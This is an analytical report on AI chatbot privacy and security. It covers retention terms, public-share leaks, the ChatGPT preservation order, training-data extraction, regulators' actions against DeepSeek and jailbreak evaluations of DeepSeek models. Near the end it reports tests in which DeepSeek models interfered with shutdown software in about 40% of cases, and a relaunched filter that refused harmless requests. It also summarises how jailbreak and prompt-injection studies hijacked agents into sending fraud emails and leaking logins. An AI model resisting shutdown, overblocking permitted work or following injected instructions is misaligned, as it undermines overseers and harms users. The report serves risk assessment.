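| Anthropic, consumer | User chooses | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if used for training | Turn off training; use incognito chats | July 10, 2026 |
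| Anthropic, business | No | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Enterprise owners can set a period | June 8, 2026 |
| Anthropic, API | No | None by default; at least 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | Zero retention, if eligible | November 25, 2026 |
| Google, consumer | Yes | 18 months; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Turn off Keep Activity, which cuts retention to 72 hours | May 5, 2026 |
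| Google, business (Gemini app) | No | 18 months | Administrators can choose 3 or 36 months, or turn history off | October 6, 2026 |
| Google, paid API | No | 55 days for abuse monitoring | Zero retention, with approval | May 18, 2026 |
| Microsoft, consumer | Yes, in most countries | 18 months | Turn off training | August 15, 2026 |
| Microsoft, business | No | Set by the organisation | Already excluded from training | August 15, 2026 |
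| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI API | No | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Approved customers can avoid storage for human review | 2025 |

The Azure terms are the oldest in the table and the most likely to have changed. Anthropic's API terms have become harder to interpret. In June 2026, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* stated that Anthropic deleted API content within 30 days. By November, *API and data retention* stated that Anthropic did not keep conversation content by default. Customers for whom the difference matters would need to settle it in their contract.

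Developers should also check whether they are on Google's paid or free API. Under the April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, human reviewers may read what developers send to the free service, and Google tells developers not to submit confidential information to it. A team could easily test a prototype on the free service with real customer records before reading the terms. Even on the paid service, Google now saves separate logs for the developer's own use. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these logs are on by default for the main type of request in projects created since October 26, 2026.

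### Conversations that users made public

In July 2025 Fast Company reported that a Google search could find about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health, relationships and other private matters. When ChatGPT users created a link to a conversation, they could tick a checkbox to make it discoverable. The explanation that the conversation could then appear in web searches was in smaller text underneath. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately and asked search engines to take the pages down. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that the feature had made it too easy to share conversations by accident. OpenAI could not recall copies that other people had already made, and 404 Media later reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations.

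The following month, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. When a user pressed the share button, xAI created a web page that search engines could find, and Forbes reported that the company did not warn users of this. Some pages included files that users had uploaded.

Meta launched its AI app in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover. By June, journalists had found people posting questions about their health, legal troubles and finances, often under names that led to their social media profiles. Conversations stayed private unless users chose to share and then post them, but the content of many posts suggested that their writers had not understood who would see them. Meta later added a warning.

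It is debatable whether these cases were data breaches. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the accidental loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A provider can argue that its security worked as intended, because it published the page at the user's request, as a blogging service would. It can also argue that treating every regretted post as a breach would make it responsible for its users' judgement.

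It is hard to say that a user authorised a disclosure she did not know she was making. The conversation may also contain information about a patient, an employee or a relative who never chose to share it.

Whether these cases count as breaches matters because a company must usually report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours and, if the risk to the people affected is high, tell them too. Under the legal definition, the ChatGPT case looks least like a breach, since users ticked a box that described the result. The Grok case looks most like one, although it is still unclear whether any security measure failed. But the GDPR also requires companies to design their products so that, by default, personal data does not become available to an unlimited number of people without the individual's intervention. That rule fits these cases better than the law on breaches, because applying it means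 looking at what the button and its wording led people to expect, and because a company can break it without a security failure.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. The publishers argued that some users were probably deleting the chats in which they had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy commitments to people outside the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

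According to *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with zero-retention agreements. When affected users deleted a chat, it disappeared from view, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system. OpenAI ordinarily promised users of the affected ChatGPT plans that it would remove deleted chats within 30 days, but the promise had always excluded chats it was legally required to keep.

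OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October. The publishers could still seek access to the logs OpenAI had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from older logs, so it could include chats from users who had never deleted anything. Users had no say in whether their chats were handed over, though a confidentiality order limits who can see them.

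The order shows that retention settings can matter a great deal even when a provider is honest and secure, because no court can make a company produce a conversation it never stored.

### What a model can repeat from its training

Deleting a conversation from a database doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when a user opts out, her data stays in models the company has already trained and in training runs it has already started. How much this matters depends partly on memorisation, a model's tendency to reproduce passages of its training text word for word.

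*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), reports the best-known test on a live chatbot. The researchers found that an endlessly repetitive task could make ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, stop answering in its usual way and print text from its training data. They checked the output against a huge collection of web text and counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens matched exactly. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. Nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

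The researchers told OpenAI before they published, and ChatGPT soon began refusing such requests. The refusals blocked one way of extracting the text, but the text remained in the model. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four newer systems with well-known books. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of the first Harry Potter novel without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of it almost word for word, but only after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. Those models have since been replaced, but the experiment shows that a jailbreak can release memorised text as well as forbidden advice.

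A famous novel is a poor stand-in for a private conversation because it appears in training data many times, in whole or in part. Earlier research found that models memorise repeated text far more often than text that appears once. The risk of a stranger extracting one particular chat therefore seems small. It would be higher for text that many users paste in, such as a company's standard confidential contract.

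Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that models do not store text like a database and are specially trained not to repeat personal data. Microsoft similarly says that its models learn general relationships in language rather than memorising specific conversations, and that it filters their output. These statements reasonably describe how models usually work, but the experiments show that some passages of training text can be recovered. Training a model not to repeat personal data is a form of safety training and has the weaknesses described earlier.

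Memorisation also has legal consequences. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, advised that a company can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it shows that the chance of anyone extracting that data is insignificant. Otherwise, data protection law may apply to the model itself, and a request to delete personal data becomes much harder to satisfy.

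### What regulators have done

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to stop a major chatbot. On March 30, 2023, ten days after the caching fault that exposed some ChatGPT users' details, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, had not properly informed people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on April 28 after adding clearer notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

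In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for these failings and for not notifying it of the March 2023 leak. It also ordered the company to run a six-month campaign informing the public about how ChatGPT uses data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the penalty in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

The 2023 suspension has had more influence than the fine, which took 20 months to arrive and was then annulled. Within a month, the suspension led to changes in the product, including a way to object to training. The European Data Protection Board has since accepted that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training, provided the company shows that it needs the data and has weighed the effect on people. National regulators still have to judge each case. In April 2025, Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans'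 public posts on X to train Grok.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began that summer. According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), the agency reportedly asked for documents on privacy policies as well as safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies.

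The subpoenas do not mean that either company broke the law. But the wording of the terms in the table matters under the FTC's approach. A company could face a case if it promises to delete chats in 30 days and doesn't, even though openly keeping them for years may not be deceptive under American law.

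## DeepSeek as a test case for both weaknesses

People can use DeepSeek's chatbot through the company's app or website, which gives DeepSeek their conversations. They can also download the model and run it on their own machines, without any filters that DeepSeek puts around it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release their leading models for download, so their customers don't face quite the same choice.

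### January 2025

Researchers found both weaknesses in DeepSeek within days of each other at the end of January 2025. The company had just released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American models at a much lower reported training cost.

Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful behaviours, and ran an automated search for a jailbreak for each one. The search succeeded all 50 times against DeepSeek's model, and the assessment cost less than $50. According to SecurityWeek, the same method succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models tested.

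A rate of 96% is only two requests lower than the 100% that made headlines, and with so few requests, R1's true rate could have been as low as about 94%. The test is good evidence that R1 was very easy to jailbreak and that o1 was much harder, but poor evidence that R1 was uniquely weak. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged the model's safety, but a test of the finished model can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that DeepSeek put little effort into safety training. Cisco, which sells filters for AI systems, recommends in its write-up that companies use filters from outside suppliers.

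The data-protection failure was more basic. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, began examining DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open. Fortune (2025) reported that it required no password. It contained more than a million log entries dating from January 6, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text. A visitor could have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it.

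Nobody outside the company knows how many users this exposed, because one conversation can produce many log entries and Wiz limited its search to avoid intruding further. Somebody else may have found the database before Wiz did. Wiz, like Cisco, gains from publicity about poor security, but its main finding, that the database required no password, depends much less on the tester's judgement than Cisco's does.

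### Italy and South Korea

Italy's Garante wrote to DeepSeek on January 28, 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante disagreed, because the GDPR covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU. On January 30 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

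The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists DeepSeek's breaches. The company had published its privacy policy only in English, had not given a legal basis for each use of people's data, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. It stored the data in China, which the Garante considered a breach of the GDPR's security rules. It had also failed to answer the Garante's main questions.

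The order had little practical effect. Longo reports in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already installed the app could still use it, and that the website still worked. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers but could not require them to block the site, because Italian law provides for such blocking for illegal betting and copyright infringement, but not for privacy breaches. When the Garante acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users itself. Longo suggests that American companies tend to comply because they have offices and a lot of business in Europe, while DeepSeek had no office there and little interest in the market.

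The Garante's order forbidding DeepSeek to process Italians' data has no end date, and the authority kept its wider inquiry open. DeepSeek has since been more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, AGCM, in a separate consumer-protection case. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that the company promised to change how its chatbot treats Italian users and agreed to report on its progress within 120 days, or face a reopened investigation and a fine of up to €10 million. According to AGCM's decision, people in Italy have been able to reach DeepSeek's web chat since November 2023.

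South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that between January 15 and February 15, 2025, DeepSeek sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without getting consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Volcano, a Chinese affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, received users' prompts and information about their devices. DeepSeek told the commission that the transfers were meant to improve the service and that it had stopped sending prompts to Volcano on April 10, The Express Tribune reported.

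The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected about 1.5 million users. It seems to have multiplied the app's roughly 50,000 daily users by 30 days, which would count someone who used the app daily for the whole month as 30 people. The real number of people was probably much smaller.

The commission objected that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a cloud provider without telling them or obtaining proper consent, and had given them no way to opt out of having their prompts used for training. Many companies rent computing from a cloud provider, so sending prompts to one is not unusual. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) reports that the commission asked the company to delete the prompts it had already transferred and to establish a legal basis for future transfers. MLex's *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after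 privacy compliance* reports that DeepSeek agreed to make changes and resumed the service it had suspended in February. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on November 27, 2025.

DeepSeek cooperated more with the Korean regulator than with the Garante, probably because it wanted to keep offering its app in South Korea. Both regulators acted against DeepSeek's own service. Their findings do not apply to a company in Milan or Seoul that runs the downloaded model on its own servers, because that company sends DeepSeek no data.

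### Weights, API and guardrails

Three later tests examined DeepSeek's models in different set-ups. CAISI ran the model parameters (weights) itself, and its parent agency, NIST, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API for FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the August 2026 version with and without guardrails (extra safeguards around the model).

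| Test | Version and set-up | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | R1-0528, downloaded weights | Answered 94% of malicious requests |
| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | V4 Pro, official API | 98–100% of attacks succeeded |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | V4 Pro 0813, with and without guardrails | Safety scores fell by about 40–65 points out of 100; guardrails improved them by 18.2–47.3 |

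The rows do not form a trend, because the attacks, requests and scoring all differed.

When CAISI used a common jailbreak technique on overtly malicious requests, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, answered 94% of them. The American models used for comparison (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) answered 8%. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the companies' APIs. That was possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but the public cannot download GPT-5 or Opus 4. If CAISI reached those through their makers' services, they may have had filters that the DeepSeek models lacked. Part of the gap could then be due to filters and the rest to better safety training.

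CAISI's mandate is another reason to treat its findings with caution. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and its duties include assessing the systems of "adversaries" and their security weaknesses. When CAISI released the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The same government ordered DeepSeek's technology removed from most civilian federal systems in October 2026, according to *US Bans DeepSeek AI From Civilian Government Systems Over Security Concerns* (2026).

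This casts more doubt on the choice of comparison than on the 94% figure, which fits what Cisco and FAR.AI found with other attacks. CAISI has also published results in DeepSeek's favour. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, but cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. That evaluation did not cover jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's test is more informative about the service DeepSeek sells. Through the official API, V4 Pro refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded almost every time. A buyer who tried only a few obvious questions would have missed this weakness. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

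The easiest attack took about 15 minutes of effort. Somebody had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. Struppek and colleagues used it unchanged on V4 Pro, and it needed only an ordinary user message. The other two attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes and relied on controls that developers have but app users normally don't, such as the system prompt. DeepSeek had evidently not blocked this published jailbreak by retraining the model or filtering its API, although a filter for one known text is among the easiest safeguards to add.

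FAR.AI benefits from showing that models fail the security standard it promotes, but Grok and Gemini did just as badly in the tests Timm and colleagues ran for it. Struppek and colleagues do not report how many requests they made. However, two of their success rates are 99.6%, which would take more than 200 attempts to produce, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, provides the only direct comparison of the same model with and without guardrails. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that seven of the consultancy's 36 evaluations tested resistance to adaptive attacks. The drop in safety scores under attack varied by subject, and the guardrails helped most in biology.

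These ranges give a rough idea of how much protection the guardrails restored, assuming that Concordia measured the losses without guardrails and used the same attacks for both figures. Every subject lost at least about 40 points, so where the guardrails regained only 18.2 points, they restored less than half of the loss. In biology, they regained 47.3 points of a loss of at most about 65, or at least about 73%. An attacker would therefore still have found useful gaps in some subjects with the guardrails on.

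DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for this evaluation. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings, and Concordia says the two agreed the fee in advance. These are good terms, but a consultancy that hopes for more work still has some reason to be lenient. Leniency seems a minor worry for the jailbreak results, which are unflattering, but the more favourable findings need more care. Concordia found the August version much safer than the April one and, with guardrails on, at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. The comparison with other models means little unless they also had guardrails.

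Fangcun AI, a Chinese group that took no money from DeepSeek, provides a partial check on Concordia's results. In October 2026 it tested a newer model, V4.1 Flash, through the public API. Like Concordia, it measured whether the model would interfere with software meant to shut it down, though it did not study jailbreaks. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did so in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. Concordia's figure for V4 Pro was 40% without guardrails and 12% with them. The close match may be a coincidence, because the models and tests differed and both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise a test. Still, Concordia does not appear to have treated DeepSeek more leniently than Fangcun did.

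Fangcun's result through the public API is much closer to Concordia's figure without guardrails than to its figure with them, which also raises doubt about whether the public API includes the guardrails Concordia tested. Concordia's results would reassure ordinary customers only if it does. Repeating FAR.AI's three attacks on the August version through the official API would be an easy way to check.

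### Keeping the data or keeping the filters

Some conflict between keeping data private and keeping DeepSeek's filters is unavoidable, because a filter has to read text to check it. A provider can't screen conversations it never receives, or notice that one user has spent all night trying to make a weapon.

Using the app and running the model also put different people at risk. Leaked conversations harm users and the people they wrote about, while jailbreaks mostly harm outsiders. A hospital using a chatbot to summarise patients' letters could sensibly give up DeepSeek's filters to keep those letters on its own servers, since its doctors are unlikely to ask for help with explosives. Giving up the filters would be riskier for a free public chatbot, because some of its users will certainly ask for such help.

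How much protection an operator gives up by not using the provider's API depends on how good the provider's filters are. In May 2026, an operator who avoided DeepSeek's official API gave up almost nothing, at least against the attacks FAR.AI used, because the API failed nearly every time anyway. A customer who chose the API for its safeguards would have handed over the data and received almost no protection. If Concordia's guardrails are now standard, the loss is larger, at 18 to 47 points under attack. It would probably be larger still with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models resisted FAR.AI's attacks much better, if they offered the same choice.

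An operator can restore some of this protection by adding its own filters. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a rare test of several filters on a DeepSeek model, in which researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2 to plan a robot's actions and attacked it with five kinds of jailbreak. Without a filter, 41.91% of malicious instructions ended in the harmful result, compared with 47.74% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Every filter lowered DeepSeek's figure. Planning a robot's movements is very different from answering questions, so the reductions may differ in size for chatbots.

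However, filters protect only the service where they are installed. A criminal who wants help with malware can download the same model and run it without filters. A careful company can make its own chatbot safer, but this doesn't reduce the wider danger from a model that anyone can run.

Running the model on its own servers does not fully protect a company's data, either. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed users' login details to the attacker. If a company lets such an agent read outsiders' emails and send its own, an attacker could steal the files that the company kept away from DeepSeek. The model's weakness to manipulation then becomes a data-protection problem,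 wherever the model is hosted. The company could also leave its conversation logs open to the internet, as Wiz found that DeepSeek had done.

Jailbreaks are also harder to fix because DeepSeek cannot update downloaded copies. When a new jailbreak appears, the operator has to notice it and then add a filter or install a newer version. Upgrading may not help, since the attack written for V3.2 worked just as well on its successor.

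A company can also rent the model from another provider. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes a trial service that runs the August version under NVIDIA's own terms, and notes that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. Renting lets a customer avoid DeepSeek's servers without buying its own. But the host handles the conversations, so the customer needs to trust the host's promises about data instead of DeepSeek's, and to find out whether the host runs any filters.

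### How far this applies to other open-weight models

People face the same choice with any model they can download, whatever country it comes from. Losing the filters matters more for some models than for others, because makers differ in how well they train their models to resist attacks.

In July 2026, testers from Superagent.sh compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with two other open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. All three did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 on both fixed and adaptive safety tests, according to Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Ubicloud, the hosting company that commissioned the study, probably had little to gain from a bad result for models that customers can host. Nemotron is American, which suggests that weak safeguards are not limited to Chinese developers.

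OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models that CAISI tested against R1-0528, may be an example of an open-weight model with stronger training. If the 8% figure is a simple average across the four, gpt-oss cannot have answered more than 32% of the malicious requests, even if the others refused everything. That would be far below R1-0528's 94%, without help from a provider's filters. It would still not be secure, as Shida and colleagues showed by trying combined jailbreaks on its small version.

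Owners can also retrain an open-weight model to be safer. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Resisting common attacks is a modest achievement, because defences with near-perfect scores have often failed against attacks designed to defeat them. Someone else can also retrain the original model just as easily to remove its refusals.

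Some closed models have had a version of this weakness. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) described safeguards as easy to remove from R1 and also from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could retrain through paid services. The makers of those closed models could inspect the training material, restrict the service or withdraw it, whereas DeepSeek has no such control over a copy of R1 on somebody else's computer.

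## What the weaknesses mean for companies adopting chatbots

Given the evidence on jailbreaks and data leaks, a company could decide not to deploy a chatbot at all. It could reason that skilled attackers can jailbreak any chatbot, that a failure would harm the company because its chatbot speaks for it or holds its data, and that filters, restrictions and contracts reduce the risk but cannot remove it.

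Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any provider at present. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the government had just acted against it over a jailbreak. But the claim is well supported, since the UK's AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested.

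The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a company should not use anything whose risks it cannot remove. Few companies would accept that. They use email even though criminals use it to deceive their staff, and they employ people who sometimes give customers wrong information. David C's narrower advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable. That risk depends on what the chatbot can say, read and do, so the argument may hold for some uses but not others.

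### A public customer-service bot

A company can be held liable for what its customer-service chatbot tells the public. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

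The damages were only about C$650, and a small-claims decision in one Canadian province does not bind courts elsewhere. Moffatt asked the chatbot an ordinary question and got a wrong answer, so better resistance to jailbreaks would not have helped the airline. A customer who tricked a bot into promising him a free car would probably have a weaker claim, because he would struggle to show that he had honestly relied on the promise.

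In Cisco's tests, multi-turn jailbreak attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% of the time against GPT-5.4. Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations and 1,000 of them (an assumed figure) are attacks of this kind. About 112 would succeed at the lower rate and 247 at the higher one.

| Assumed hostile conversations per million | Successes at 11.16% | Successes at 24.68% |
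|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 112 | 247 |
| 10,000 | 1,116 | 2,468 |

Choosing the weaker of the two models roughly doubles the number of successes, while moving from the top row to the bottom row multiplies it by 1,000. A company that doesn't know how many of its users are hostile therefore can't get a useful forecast from a published success rate, however precise.

The test rates are also a poor guide to what happens in any one hostile conversation. The real rate would probably be lower, because most people who attack a shop's bot don't have a collection of proven prompts like the one Conley and Chang used, and a finished bot may have filters that the tested models lacked. But Cisco counted individual attacks, and its conversations contained about 4.8 attacks each. If each hostile customer made 4.8 independent attempts, the number of conversations with at least one success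 would rise from 112 to about 433, and from 247 to about 743. Real attempts are not independent, so under Cisco's conditions each total would probably fall between its two figures.

A successful attack does not always harm the company. If someone gets a retailer's bot to swear, the retailer loses nothing unless they post a screenshot, and then it suffers brief embarrassment. An unauthorised refund or the disclosure of another customer's order is more serious, and the likelihood of either depends on the tools the retailer has connected to its bot, which Cisco did not test.

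The argument against adoption is therefore weak for a bot that only answers questions from public information. It is much stronger for a bot that can issue refunds, change bookings or look up accounts on its own, but the company could keep such a bot and use ordinary software to check the customer's login and limit the size of refunds. Bots that advise people about medicines or debt are harder to defend, because a wrong answer could do serious harm before anyone at the company saw it.

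### An assistant that reads company files

Jailbreaks matter less for a company's internal assistant than for a public chatbot, because the assistant's users are employees and few of them want harmful instructions from it. The main danger is prompt injection through an outsider's email or a supplier's document.

The assistant can also expose files without any attack, because it makes existing mistakes in file permissions much easier to find. If someone accidentally leaves a folder of salary records open to all staff, nobody may notice for years. But an assistant that searches everything an employee can open may quote those records when the employee asks an innocent question about pay.

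A survey reported in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) suggests that such exposures are common. It covered 400 people responsible for IT security at British and American companies with more than 500 employees, and 47% of them had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools. Among organisations that had experienced a data incident, 77% said it involved a tool the company had approved.

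BlackFog, which commissioned the survey, sells protection against data theft and benefits from alarming figures. The 77% figure does not show that approved tools are more dangerous than unapproved ones. Staff probably use approved tools for more of their confidential work, and a security team is more likely to notice a leak from a tool it monitors. But the figure is still a good reason not to treat approval as a safeguard in itself.

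Counting successful attacks is less helpful here than it was for the public bot. One successful injection that exposes a company's merger plans could do more harm than two hundred rude answers to customers. A company should therefore consider the worst the assistant could do with its current access.

Controls cannot make the model immune to hidden instructions, but they can take away its means of leaking data, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode tries to do. The premise that controls cannot remove the risk is therefore least convincing here. An assistant that reads only internal documents and cannot send anything outside the company gives an attacker few openings, but employees often want help with messages from outside. For a hospital or a law firm, the risk seems serious enough to rule out an assistant that reads those messages, opens private files and sends replies without approval, but not one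 that lacks at least one of those abilities.

### Staff using their own accounts

A company that decides against deploying a chatbot may still have hundreds of employees using one. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Security specialists use the term "shadow AI" for employees' use of AI systems without their organisation's approval.

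Other companies restricted chatbots in 2023 and later gave their staff an approved alternative. JPMorgan Chase limited employees' use of ChatGPT early that year. By August 2024, CNBC reported, the bank was giving tens of thousands of employees its own assistant, which used OpenAI's technology. It may still have restricted the use of public chatbot accounts.

The largest apparently independent survey of how employees use AI is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, and put the workplace questions to those who had jobs. Academics led the study, but KPMG has an interest in the results because it sells advice on managing AI.

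Among employees who used AI at work, 48% had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public tool, including 14% who said they did so rarely. Some 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Giving staff an approved chatbot evidently does not stop all of them from using the free ones.

Misuse was most common among AI users whose employers had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% where the employer had a policy guiding its use and 33% where it had no policy. The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

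The comparison is weaker evidence for that than it looks. It covers only people who use AI, and those who keep using it under a ban are presumably the employees most willing to break rules. A ban could persuade many others to stop, and they would no longer be counted. For example, if 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI and 33% of them misuse it, about 20 people misuse it. If a ban cut the number of users to 20 and 67% of those misused it, there would be about 13. The rate would have doubled while the number of people misusing AI fell by a third. Misuse also seems to include breaking company policy, which is difficult at companies that have no policy. The survey does show that considerable misuse continues under bans, and that employees then have a reason to hide it.

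Newer surveys report even higher figures, but they seem to come from technology suppliers. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month, apparently drawing on research by the office-equipment company Ricoh. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. That survey apparently came from PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT failures. Their questions differ too much from the Melbourne study's to show whether the problem has grown.

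The cost of unapproved chatbot use is harder to establish. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites IBM's 2025 finding that one in five organisations had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI, and that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations where such use was common. IBM sells security services, so it has an interest in high estimates. Organisations that fail to notice unapproved chatbots may also be careless in other ways that make breaches expensive, so the chatbots may not account for all of the extra cost.

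The argument against adoption is strongest for consumer accounts, where the company has no contract with the provider, cannot choose how long the provider keeps conversations and cannot see what employees typed. But refusing to deploy a chatbot does not stop employees from using these accounts. If they would otherwise use several hundred private accounts, an approved assistant may be safer despite the faults described above, provided employees find it good enough to use.

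### When a jailbreak takes the model away

A jailbreak can also hurt companies that were not attacked, because they can lose access to the model. A government order shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 after Amazon reported a bypass. The order reached Anthropic on a Friday afternoon, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic had to cut off every customer at once, including the selected partners who used Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time government intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

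Security teams lost the most from the ban. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, says in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". As customers and suppliers of AI, they had an interest in restoring access, but the ban did stop defensive work.

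Most ordinary customers probably lost less, because Anthropic's other models kept running and few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The same order would do far more damage to a company that had spent a year building its customer service around a model.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back on July 1. Anthropic's new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions. Any company that had tested the model in its first three days needed to repeat those tests. Customers who bought access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service had to wait longer for it to return than Anthropic's direct customers.

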